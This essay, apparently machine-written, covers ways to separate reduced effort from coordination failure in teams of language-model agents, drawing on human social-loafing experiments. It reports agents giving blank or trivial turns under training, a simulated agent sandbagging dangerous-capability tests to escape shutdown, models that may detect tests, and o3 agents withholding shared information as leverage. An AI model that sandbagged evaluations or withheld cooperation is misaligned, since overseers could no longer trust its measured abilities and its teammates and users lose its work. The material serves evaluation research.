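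The *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a joint product, assigns those four as well. It imagines the members joining one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order of arrival. If $v(S)$ is the score of a set of agents $S$ and the full team $N$ has $n$ members, the value for agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

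With two agents there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 2 |
| B, then A | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

The values add up to 12, the team's score. But B wrote six functions in the team, as many as it writes alone. It gets credit for two or four of them, depending on the method, because the agents' work overlapped, not because B reduced its effort.

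The full Shapley calculation requires a score for every possible sub-team, or 16 scores for four agents and 1,024 for ten. Rerunning a team without one member also changes the messages everyone else sees, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The remaining agents may then behave differently, or even take over the missing agent's job.

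Jiang and colleagues' alternative uses a single run. A language model traces each scored part of the final output back to the messages it drew on, and the Shapley calculation uses those links instead of reruns. In a medical question-answering team of three agents, this method took 85.7 percent fewer model calls than running every sub-team. The two methods ranked contributions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The result depends on the tracing model identifying the links correctly, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that only one set of links is correct.

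One of their examples shows how hard it can be to judge an agent's effort from its contribution. Agent A supplies background facts, B finds the key evidence, C rewrites that evidence as a prompt, D writes a longer summary, and E produces the answer from B's evidence. Only B and E are necessary for the answer, so each receives half the credit and A, C and D receive none. Those three did some work, but E didn't use it, which looks more like a coordination problem than an effort problem.

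### The lazy agent

The best-known evidence of low contribution in trained teams of language models comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies pairs of agents that take turns on maths problems. A *meta-thinking agent* plans and monitors progress, and a *reasoning agent* carries out the steps. Both are the same model with different instructions. An existing training method, ReMA, rewards the pair for the final answer without measuring what each agent contributed.

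Zhang and colleagues measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn's text and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. They quantified the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical with and without the blocked text.

They compared three settings, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of 500 maths problems:

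| Setting | Correct answers | Influence of the reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% | Substantial |
| After ReMA training | 74.4% | Far below the meta-thinking agent's |
| After ReMA training, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% | Closer to the meta-thinking agent's, but weaker than before training |

In a separate training run, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

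The differences in accuracy are too small to support any conclusion. On 500 problems, 0.6 percentage points is three problems, which chance could easily produce. The changes in influence are much more striking, but the third setting changed more than effort. Its instructions also told the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to its partner, so influence may have become more even because the instructions divided the work more clearly.

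Zhang and colleagues also explain why training would produce such behaviour. ReMA divides the learning signal from each turn by the number of turns in the conversation, so that long conversations don't dominate training. If $Z_t$ is the signal at turn $t$ and $T$ is the number of turns, the update is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Suppose the agents reach a point where one reply would end the conversation after two turns and another would extend it to six, and both lead to the right answer. The training signal is divided by the number of turns, so if the two signals were equal before division, training reinforces the first reply three times as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied turns were consistently shorter than others, so training that favored short conversations could also have taught the agents to be lazy.

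When two conversations both fail, though, Zhang and colleagues' formula penalizes the shorter one more, because a smaller divisor makes a penalty larger too. The paper says that the division favours short conversations in this case as well, because training penalizes the shorter one less. The pull toward short conversations must therefore be weaker than the paper suggests.

The division seems to harm the team's performance. Zhang and colleagues built an improved training method that removes it, rewards influential turns, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Restoring only the division lowered accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3 to 47.9 percent. That comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the laziness came back.

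Low influence doesn't prove low effort. A reasoning agent that uses thousands of tokens to check a plan and then replies that the plan is correct may barely affect the next turn. If its partner repeats everything it says, blocking the original turn will also change little, because the model can still read the same content in the partner's turns. High influence can also be misleading, since a confused message may derail the whole conversation.

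Even a blank turn can be ambiguous. In one of the paper's transcripts, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent left its turn blank and then gave 2,520 as the final answer. The blank turn may show low effort, since a quick check would have caught the mistake. The agent may also have seen nothing left to do, since its partner had already done the calculation and had not asked for anything. To establish effort loss, the evaluator would have to show that the same agent checks such calculations when it works alone.

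### Shuffling the record to test coordination

When agents coordinate, each agent's actions fit what the others are doing at the time. A shuffle test checks for this fit by keeping each agent's recorded actions but changing how they line up with its teammates' actions. Every agent does as much in the shuffled record as in the real one, so a difference between the two can't come from effort.

Suppose two agents must make their guesses add up to 40 in every round. One guesses 30, 10, 30, 10 and the other 10, 30, 10, 30, so they succeed every time. If the evaluator shifts the second agent's guesses by one round, the totals become 60, 20, 60, 20. Each agent still alternates between 10 and 30, but their guesses are no longer coordinated.

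She could instead swap guesses between the agents at random within each round. The totals would still be 40, but neither agent would have a consistent pattern. This second shuffle tests whether it matters which agent makes which guess.

Riedl applied both ideas to a harder version of the game. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings above and below the target, so they have to take on different roles.

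The main experiment used 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and a suggested search strategy. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

The analysis had four steps:

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from each guess, so that a positive number means the agent contributed more than its share.
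2. Calculate how well the agents' current guesses, taken together, predict what happens in the next round.
3. Shuffle the record 200 times and repeat the calculation each time.
4. Subtract the median shuffled result from the real one, and test whether the difference is above zero across groups.

One of the quantities in step 2 is *synergy*, the information that two agents' guesses provide only in combination. If a lamp changes state whenever exactly one of two switches moves, knowing about one switch tells you nothing about the lamp, but knowing about both tells you everything. Riedl splits the information that a pair's current guesses carry about their next guesses into four parts:

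$$I = U_i + U_j + R + S,$$

where $U_i$ and $U_j$ are what each agent alone provides, $R$ is what either would provide, and $S$ is the synergy.

About 32 percent of groups showed significant synergy by this measure. The share was 37 percent with the plain rules, 44 percent with personas, and 18 percent when agents also thought about one another. A second measure, of how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, was near zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. Riedl concludes that the agents told to think about others had aligned themselves with the shared goal, while the other groups had complex patterns that weren't directed at it.

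However, the groups told to think about others did not win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy ($R$) predicted success on its own, though groups with high levels of both did better. A shuffle test can therefore detect that agents' behaviour is related, but it does not show whether the relationship helps or how many points were lost to poor coordination.

The meaning of a positive result also depends on what the shuffle destroys. The main text of Riedl's paper describes a shuffle that preserves each agent's own behaviour over time but breaks its alignment with the others, like the one-round shift above. The appendix describes moving short blocks of rounds for all agents together. In the two-agent example, this would leave every total at 40, so it would preserve the coordination within rounds but break the link between one round and the next, including each agent's own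 habits. A positive result against this shuffle may therefore partly reflect habits rather than coordination. Riedl first removes steady trends from each agent's guesses, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

Shared feedback can also make agents look coordinated. All ten hear "too high" at the same time and may all lower their guesses without considering one another. To allow for this, Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that each follow a fixed search and ignore the others. With this comparison, a stricter version of the synergy analysis still found synergy only among the agents told to think about others. When Riedl removed trends instead, the same version found synergy only in the other two conditions. Conclusions about which groups coordinate therefore depend heavily on the baseline.

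For the coding team, the evaluator could count collisions, where two agents edit the same file within five minutes of each other, then shift each agent's log in time by a random amount and count again. If the real run has far fewer collisions than the shifted ones, the agents are probably avoiding each other; if the counts are similar, they are probably working without regard to each other. The shifts should stay within periods when the same files were available to every agent, because otherwise the project's schedule could create or prevent collisions by itself.

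### Unable, or holding back?

An agent that spends its usual budget and still does badly on an evaluation might be underperforming on purpose, which AI safety researchers call *sandbagging*. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test designed to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using only a sequence of scores.

The agent in this study is a simulated decision-maker, not a language model, and it faces 50 tests of dangerous ability. On each test it chooses one of five actions, which lead to scores between 0 and 90 with known probabilities. The agent's goal is to score highly, but if its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down. If the total stays below the threshold, the agent can act without restriction for a further period. The best strategy is often to sandbag by choosing weak actions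 during the tests.

The test compares two explanations of the scores $r$. Let $f_0(r)$ be their probability if the agent follows the best sandbagging strategy, and $f_1(r)$ their probability if it is incompetent, which Dyer and colleagues model as always choosing the weakest action. The test rejects sandbagging when

$$\frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)} > b,$$

where the evaluator picks $b$ according to how often she is willing to clear an agent that is in fact sandbagging.

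Suppose that at some point a sandbagging agent would choose the second most dangerous action, while an incompetent agent would choose the weakest. The second most dangerous action scores 70 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.1. The weakest scores 70 with probability 0.01 and 0 with probability 0.95. A score of 70 therefore favors sandbagging by a factor of 60, and a score of 0 favors incompetence by a factor of 9.5. If both agents would choose the weakest action, the score does not help distinguish them.

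This explains the simulation results. With a threshold of 500 points, a sandbagger can occasionally choose stronger actions, and the test distinguished sandbaggers from incompetent agents almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, a single score of 90 uses up nearly all of the allowance. A sandbagger that expects even 100 steps of freedom afterwards behaves so much like an incompetent agent that the test is almost useless.

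The assumptions are strong even when the threshold is generous. The evaluator has to know the score probabilities for every action, the threshold the agent believes in, and how long the agent expects to be free afterwards. The agent has to follow the best strategy exactly, and Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent might anticipate the test and change its behaviour. Real incompetence is also more varied than always choosing the worst option. For example, a weak coding agent usually gets the easy functions right and the hard ones wrong.

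An evaluator of a team has one advantage here, because solo runs show what each agent can do. For subtasks an agent also performs alone, she can replace the crude model of incompetence with its record from those solo runs. She still needs a model of how the agent behaves when it holds back. She could instruct it to do as little as possible and record the results, but it may hold back differently on instruction than when it loafs in a team.

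## Testing an agent that only believes it has teammates

An evaluator can test how an agent behaves when it thinks others share the work by telling it that it has teammates and letting it work alone, a design known as a *pseudo-team*. Coordination loss is zero because nobody else is working, so the agent can't duplicate a teammate's function, overwrite a file or wait for a message that never comes. If the agent does worse than when it knows it is alone, and nothing else differs between the two runs, the belief in teammates must have caused the drop.

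The difficult part is making sure that nothing else differs. The psychologists who invented the design got this slightly wrong the first time.

### Five men pretending to pull

In a follow-up to their rope-pulling experiment, Ingham and colleagues tested 36 male students individually, each alongside five confederates who posed as fellow subjects but only pretended to pull. The student wore a blindfold, supposedly because the experiment was about visual feedback, and always stood at the front of the rope. The confederate behind him made the rope sway by an inch or two, and the student heard occasional sounds of exertion. Pretests had shown that this much sway suggested that others were pulling but did not affect the force on the gauge. Between turns, the student took off his blindfold and watched the confederates strain at the rope. None of the students became suspicious, and they often laughed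 in surprise when the experimenters explained the trick afterwards.

Students who thought one other man was pulling with them pulled at 90 percent of their solo strength. They pulled at 85 percent when they thought they were in a group of three and 86 percent when they thought they were in a group of six, so imaginary partners beyond the second did not weaken their pull further.

If these figures are comparable with those for the real groups (91 percent in pairs, 82 in threes and 78 in sixes), reduced effort explains all of the loss in pairs, 15 of the 18 points lost in threes, and 14 of the 22 points lost in sixes. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, concluded that reduced effort accounts for virtually all of the loss, which fits the pairs better than the sixes. The comparison is also loose because the real groups were different men without blindfolds.

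Latané and colleagues credit Levinger, one of the original experimenters, with noticing a more serious problem. Subjects who weren't pulling stood and watched, so a student who pulled alone had five onlookers, while a student who thought he was pulling in a group of six had none. Students may have pulled harder alone because people were watching them, in which case the drop would not show that having partners makes people slack.

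### Shouting in headphones

Latané and colleagues removed the audience problem by having people make noise instead of pulling a rope. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or in groups of two, four or six. Groups of six produced only 40 percent of the combined sound pressure of six separate performances. This result had the same ambiguity as Ringelmann's, since sound waves can cancel one another and people may shout in different directions or peak at different moments.

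Their second experiment separated the two losses. Six new groups of six men sat in a soundproof room wearing blindfolds and headphones. Before each trial, a recording announced the letters of the men who were to shout. A tape of six people shouting then played at 90 decibels, so nobody could hear himself or anyone else. On some trials the experimenters switched one man's headphones to a different track. He heard that he would shout with one other man or in the full group of six, while the other five heard that he would shout alone. Each man shouted 24 times, sometimes alone, sometimes in real groups and sometimes in these pseudo-groups.

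The arrangement needed no confederates, because the participants all took turns being deceived. It also kept the audience constant, because the same people were in the room on every trial and only the experimenters could see who was shouting.

The output per person, as a percentage of what the men produced alone, was:

| | Pairs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-group | 82 | 74 |
| Real group | 66 | 36 |
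| Effort loss (100 minus pseudo-group) | 18 | 26 |
| Coordination loss (pseudo-group minus real group) | 16 | 38 |

In groups of six, reduced effort accounts for 26 of the 64 points lost, or 41 percent, and coordination loss accounts for the other 38. Latané and colleagues put effort's share at half, judging by areas on a graph that covers both pairs and groups of six, and the two losses are about equal in pairs.

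The same figures can also be written as a product. If $e$ is the pseudo-group's output per person and $g$ the real group's, both as fractions of solo output, then

$$g = e \times \frac{g}{e}, \qquad 0.36 = 0.74 \times 0.49.$$

Each man shouted at 74 percent of his solo strength, and the group then produced 49 percent of the combined total of those weaker shouts. The coordination loss looks larger as a proportion than it did by subtraction, because the subtraction measured it on voices that were already quieter. At full strength, the same proportional loss would have been 51 points instead of 38, so the split between coordination loss and reduced effort depends on which one the evaluator subtracts first.

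The product is more natural if coordination wastes a fixed proportion of the members' effort. That seems plausible for sound but less so for the coding team, because if four agents each edit half as many files, the number of clashes between them could easily fall by more than half.

Both calculations need real-group and pseudo-group figures from the same experiment. The better-known 40 percent doesn't belong with the 74 percent because it comes from the first experiment, where men shouting alone produced only about half as much sound pressure as in the second. Combining the two figures gives a coordination loss of 34 points instead of 38. That error is small, but mixing solo baselines in another evaluation could produce a larger one.

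The calculations also assume that people try equally hard in real and pseudo-groups. This was reasonable because the men wore headphones and couldn't tell which kind of group they were in. But language-model agents in a real team can read one another's messages, and an agent that sees a teammate finish nothing may do less itself. A pseudo-team shows only the effort lost because an agent believes it has teammates, so the loss in a real team could be larger or smaller.

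### A pseudo-team for language models

Deceiving a language-model agent takes much less staging, because an agent in a real team usually learns about its teammates from its prompt anyway. The evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task on which more work earns a higher score, and which the agent can do fairly well alone but not perfectly. If it always gets full marks, it could do much less work without losing any.
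2. Write one prompt and vary a single passage. Keep the task, tools, token budget and total length the same, and put the passage in the same place.
3. In the solo version, state that the agent is working alone. In the team versions, state that it is one of two, three, four or eight agents. In a further control, replace the passage with equally long text that has nothing to do with teammates, such as a description of the server.
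4. Send the agent nothing from its supposed teammates. Even a short progress report would give it something to react to.
5. Start every run with an empty context, and record the agent's work, its reasoning and its final answer separately.

Any extra material can distract a model, so the test includes a control with irrelevant text. Suppose a coding agent finishes 10 subtasks when its prompt says it is alone, 9.5 when the prompt describes the server, and 8 when the prompt says it has three teammates. The statement about teammates then accounts for a drop of 1.5 subtasks rather than 2, and distraction probably accounts for the other 0.5.

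Detecting differences this small requires many runs. If the agent's score has a standard deviation of two subtasks across runs, the evaluator needs about 63 runs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-subtask difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

An agent that starts each run with an empty context has no later run to save its tokens for, which avoids a problem with the human experiments. Latané and colleagues point out that their subjects may have saved their strength in groups to shout louder alone, when the experimenters could tell whose shout it was. That would exaggerate the difference between the two conditions.

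Testing several team sizes shows whether the effect grows with the number of teammates. Latané and colleagues found that effort in their pseudo-groups fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.14}$, where $n$ is the stated size of the group. Three sizes are too few to establish a formula, but both this curve and the rope-pulling results suggest that most of the effect comes from the first one or two partners. An evaluator who tested only teams of eight and sixteen might see no difference and miss a large drop from one agent to two.

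To measure coordination loss as well, she should run a real team on the same task with the same wording, as Latané and colleagues did in their second experiment.

### Simulated auditors

The closest study of current language models is Shehata and Li's. They gave each model a passage from GAIA (general assistant tasks), SWE-bench (software repairs) or Multi-Challenge (long conversations), which served only as background. The model's task was to find a reference code by following a chain of three facts through about 500 tokens of irrelevant system logs.

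The prompt also said that a team of named models would audit the answer and correct any errors. It listed zero, one, two, three or five auditors, none of which existed. Three models each worked through 100 problems per benchmark with each of 25 auditor line-ups, for a total of 22,500 runs.

The proportion of correct answers from the two models that were affected was:

| Model and background | No auditors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
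|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the unaffected model, was right every time on two of the benchmarks and about half the time on Multi-Challenge, regardless of how many auditors the prompt mentioned.

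This is weaker evidence of loafing than it looks, because the big drops mostly begin at two auditors, when the prompt also began to present a wrong answer as one the auditors had already agreed on. Accuracy then partly recovered in most rows as the number of auditors rose, whereas human effort fell at first and then levelled off or kept falling. The recovery is hard to interpret because the mix of auditor models changed with their number, but the pattern suggests that the false consensus caused most of the loss in accuracy.

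The condition with one auditor is closer to a true pseudo-team because its prompt didn't announce a consensus. Adding the auditor changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, including Claude's. This comparison is still imperfect. The prompt seems to have contained the wrong code in every condition, since Claude's reasoning on GAIA always mentioned it, even with no auditors. An auditor who checks an answer is also a different kind of teammate from one who does part of the work.

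The exception is GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where a single auditor cut accuracy from 0.98 to 0.25. Conformity can't explain much of this, since the model gave the planted wrong answer in only 7 percent of runs. Shehata and Li attribute the drop to disengagement, because the model ignored the suggested answer in 86 percent of runs. But with no auditors, it ignored the suggestion in 95 percent of runs and was nearly always right, so ignoring the suggestion doesn't show that it gave up on the task. Finding out what went wrong would require reading the transcripts. The model may have answered the background conversation instead of the question about the logs.

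### Is it loafing?

Shehata and Li's *loafing rate* is the share of runs in which the model adopts the planted answer, whether or not the model did the work, so it measures conformity rather than loafing.

To judge the work itself, they had a language model from a different company score each model's written reasoning from 1 to 5, according to how many of the three facts it cited. Dividing the score by five gives what they call internal validity, and subtracting the accuracy of the final answers gives the *sovereignty gap*:

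$$G = V_{\text{internal}} - A_{\text{external}}.$$

The largest gap discussed between internal validity and accuracy was 0.50, for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench with Claude and another GPT-5.4 as its auditors. Its internal validity was 0.71 and its accuracy was 0.21. If the model did find the right answer before reporting a wrong one, telling it to work harder would probably not help.

However, the validity of 0.71 is an average rating, not the share of runs in which the model found the right answer. Reasoning that cites no facts still scores 1 out of 5, or 0.20. Without auditors, the same model scored 0.99 on the same problems. Its reasoning therefore cited less evidence when it thought it had auditors, so it may have done somewhat less work as well as conforming. The evaluator should count the runs in which a complete derivation precedes a wrong answer, because the difference between the two averages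 can't show how many there were.

Shehata and Li call the other failure, in which the model skips the derivation, an *integrative reasoning bypass*. Their example is GPT-5.4 on GAIA with five auditors, where validity was 0.21 but accuracy was 0.53. They interpret the remaining correct answers as guesses.

The control results contradict that interpretation. With no auditors, GPT-5.4 also had a validity of 0.21, and all its answers were correct. It could not have guessed 100 reference codes in a row, so it must have been following the chain of facts without citing them in the reasoning that the judge saw. A low validity score for this model on this benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of how much work it did. In the September 2026 version of the paper, Shehata and Li no longer claim that they observed a complete bypass.

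An evaluator who wants to classify individual runs could use the following scheme:

| Derivation in the team condition | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | The planted wrong answer | Conformity |
| Complete but mistaken, as it often is alone | Wrong | Competence shortfall |
| Missing, though present alone | The planted wrong answer | Effort loss and conformity together |
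| Missing, though present alone | Some other wrong answer | Effort loss, unless the agent misread the task |
| Missing, as it is alone | Any | Unclear; the record doesn't show the agent's work |

A better experiment would also vary the number of teammates and their supposed answer separately. One version of the prompt would mention two auditors who have not given an answer. Another would contain the wrong code but attribute it to an old log file, to test whether the model is just as easily misled when no peers are involved. In a third, the auditors would agree on the correct code. Conformity can only raise the score in this third version, so if the model checks less than it does alone, it is relying on its peers to do the work.

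### Does the agent believe the story?

Ingham and colleagues could ask their subjects afterwards whether they had suspected anything. Shehata and Li report no comparable check, so the models may not have believed that the auditors existed. A prompt could well look artificial if it names famous models and gives their unanimous verdict but never shows a message from any of them.

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can distort the result in either direction. A model that suspects its own work is being examined may work as hard as it does alone, so the test would miss loafing that would occur in a real team. Training data also includes a lot of writing about social loafing, so a model that recognises the experiment could reduce its effort because the prompt seems to call for it, as if playing a role.

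If a model doesn't believe the prompt's claim that it has teammates, that disbelief alone is more likely to hide an effect than to create one. If accuracy or effort drops when the prompt mentions teammates, something about the statement caused the drop, whatever the model believed. If nothing changes, either the model doesn't loaf or it never believed it had teammates. The small differences between runs with no auditor and runs with one are therefore weak evidence that these models don't loaf.

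Asking the agent whether it has teammates is a poor check, because it may just repeat the prompt. The evaluator should instead ask a neutral question, such as what situation the agent was in, and ask it after the final answer so that the question can't affect the work. She can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests or missing teammates, or let the agent leave a note that its teammates will supposedly read later. If the agent explains its file names and warns about unfinished parts, it is at least acting as though somebody will read the note.

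The evaluator could make the story more convincing by borrowing from the switched headphones. She would start with a real team, let the agents exchange messages, and pause when no agent needs anything from the others. She would then make two copies of one agent's context, telling one copy that its teammates are still working and the other that they have left the project. Both copies would continue alone with the same assignment. Because they share a history of real teammates, a difference between them is easier to attribute to the belief that the others are still there. Both copies should get the same record of finished subtasks, or the one told that its teammates have left may see more work to do.

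### Doing only one's share

Even an agent that believes it has teammates can do less work for a good reason. Suppose the evaluator gives a coding agent a list of 40 subtasks and tells it that it is one of four agents on the project. If it finishes 10 and stops, it has done its share, as a sensible colleague would. But it will appear to be loafing when compared with an agent that works alone and does as much of the list as it can.

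The human experiments largely avoided this problem because a group can't divide a shout among its members. Latané and colleagues still considered whether the men were trying to make enough noise rather than as much as possible, in which case each man could do less when he had help. They thought this unlikely, since they repeatedly asked for maximum noise and had the groups answer in unison, "As loud as we can!"

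An evaluator of language models can be equally explicit by giving the agent the same 10 subtasks in every condition and stating each time that nobody else will work on them and that it should finish all 10. The solo prompt needs this statement too, because the statement might increase effort by itself. Shehata and Li's prompt included a claim that teammates would correct the agent's mistakes. The evaluator should leave this out unless she wants to study that situation, because an agent could reasonably take it as permission to submit a rough draft.

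Comparing results across team sizes provides another check. An agent that divides a fixed list equally will do half of it when it believes it has one teammate, a quarter with three, and an eighth with seven. By contrast, the men in the pseudo-groups still shouted at 74 percent of their solo strength when they believed five others were shouting too. If an agent's work falls in proportion to $1/n$, the evaluator should suspect that it read the statement about teammates as an instruction to do its share, and should rewrite the prompt before reporting any effort loss.

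## Automating one side of the exchange

A pseudo-team can't show how an agent treats a real teammate that needs something. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, by Yadav, Black and Sourbut, keeps the real teammates but has a program do part of every agent's job. The agents need information that other agents hold. The paper argues that if a program does all the asking and the team still fails, the agents must be failing to send the information. If the program instead does all the sending and the team still fails, the agents must be bad at asking or at finishing their tasks.

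The results are clear for some models, but for others, a low score with automated requests doesn't show that the agents were unwilling to help.

### A game in which sharing is free

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. At the start, each holds 10 of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Every agent has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces drawn at random from the 100. An agent that has all four can submit the task to earn $10,000 and receive a new task. A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can make as many requests, send as many pieces and submit as many tasks as it likes, all for free. Agents keep a copy of every piece they send.

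The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits. Sending a piece to a teammate therefore helps the group without changing the sender's own revenue. An entirely selfish agent would have no reason to send the piece or to refuse.

Solo runs are useless as a baseline here, because an agent working alone would hold all four pieces for only about one task in 19,000. Yadav and colleagues instead wrote a script that requests every missing piece, sends whatever teammates ask for, and submits each task as soon as it can. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about

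$$10 \times 2 \times \frac{20}{2} = 200$$

tasks. The script averaged 204, because pieces spread as agents share them and some new tasks need fewer requests.

The eight models tested, all from 2025, completed between 12 tasks (GPT-4.1-mini) and 161 (Gemini-2.5-Pro). OpenAI's o3 completed 34, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103. The paper concludes that capability does not predict cooperation, since the correlation between tasks completed and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, was only 0.16. But with eight models, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a strong relationship.

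### Asking and sending

In the *automatic requests* condition, a program asks the listed holders for every piece that an agent lacks, and does so again each round. The agents decide whether to send. In the *automatic replies* condition, the agents decide what to ask for, and a program truthfully answers every request. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the script's 204:

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
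|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The o3 team performed almost perfectly when a program answered its agents' requests, so the agents knew what to ask for and how to submit a task. When a program made the requests instead, the team performed the same as it did without automation. The problem must therefore have been in how the agents responded to one another's requests, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that the agents were withholding information.

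Gemini-2.5-Flash shows the opposite pattern. When the program made the requests, the agents sent what it asked for, and the team nearly tripled its score. Automatic replies didn't help, because the agents weren't making requests. The paper calls this a competence failure, but an agent that could have asked and didn't bother would produce the same numbers. To find out which it was, an evaluator could have each agent collect its four pieces from a database by itself. If it reliably collects all four, it has the skill, and its failure to ask teammates looks more like effort loss.

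Gemini-2.5-Pro was good at both requesting and sending. With automatic requests, it reached 99 percent, so its agents sent nearly everything requested of them. The gap in the ordinary game came mostly from incomplete or late requests.

### What the agents wrote

Agents also recorded thoughts each round that their teammates couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They call such thoughts *hard defection*. They excluded phrases such as "wait for", which could describe either a bargaining tactic or an agent still waiting for an answer.

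By this measure, 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts showed hard defection, compared with 8.1 percent for GPT-5-mini and none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The game had no market, and agents gave up nothing by sharing information, but the o3 agents often wrote as though they were in a market. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

If these thoughts reflect how the agents made decisions, which is a separate question, they support the paper's explanation of o3's low score, but not the same explanation for o3-mini. The o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged just 27 completed tasks, yet only 0.1 percent of the model's thoughts showed hard defection, so a team can evidently do very badly without its agents writing about withholding anything.

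o3 may also have withheld some information because it mistakenly thought that sending a piece meant losing it. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", though it would have kept everything anyway. The instructions use the word "transfer", and the sample prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could work this out by noticing that pieces it had sent were still on its list, but one that hadn't noticed would have had a sensible reason to be careful.

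### Does a low score show refusal?

When a program made the requests for o3-mini's agents, their performance fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent, although automatic requests should make a willing team faster or, at worst, make no difference. A general unwillingness to share can't explain the drop from 103 completed tasks to 35, because the agents shared enough to complete the 103 when they made their own requests.

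Two other measures help show what changed. *Response rate* is the number of truthful replies as a percentage of requests received, and it can exceed 100% if agents send pieces nobody requested. *Pipeline efficiency* is meant to be the percentage of tasks that an agent submits once it has all the pieces.

| | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | o3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate, no automation | 94.6 | 45.4 | 60.1 | 65.9 |
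| Response rate, automatic requests | 76.5 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 93.8 |
| Pipeline efficiency, no automation | 95.4 | 95.1 | 44.6 | 67.9 |
| Pipeline efficiency, automatic requests | 60.7 | 70.5 | 42.6 | 92.7 |
| Pipeline efficiency, automatic replies | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.3 |

Withholding can't explain the changes in pipeline efficiency, because an agent that already has all four pieces needs nothing from its teammates, and submitting the task raises its own revenue as well as the group's. The o3 agents submitted essentially every ready task when a program handled the replies, but left many unsubmitted when they had to handle replies themselves. The paper attributes any shortfall under automatic requests to agents withholding, delaying or falsifying information, which can't be right if the agents were also failing to submit their own ready tasks.

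With automatic requests, GPT-5-mini's response rate rose from 45.4 to 65.0 percent, but the number of tasks it completed fell from 79 to 38. If refusals had been the main problem, it should have completed more tasks when it answered a larger share of requests.

The automatic requests may have overloaded the agents. Each agent starts without about seven of the eight pieces that its two tasks need, so the program sends about 70 requests in the first round. To answer one, an agent has to write out the right teammate's name, the exact name of the piece and its value. Any request it misses comes back the next round, along with new ones. A team that answers promptly would never build up a backlog, but a team that falls slightly behind could keep falling further behind, which might explain why the same program helped Gemini-2.5-Flash so much and hurt o3-mini.

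Results from shorter games give this idea some support. According to an appendix, GPT-5-mini answered every request in 10-round games but only about 55 percent in 20-round games. It completed 66 tasks in the short games and 75 in the long ones, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. Since the model answered everything in the short games, it isn't simply unwilling to share, and its problems may begin when the message history gets long.

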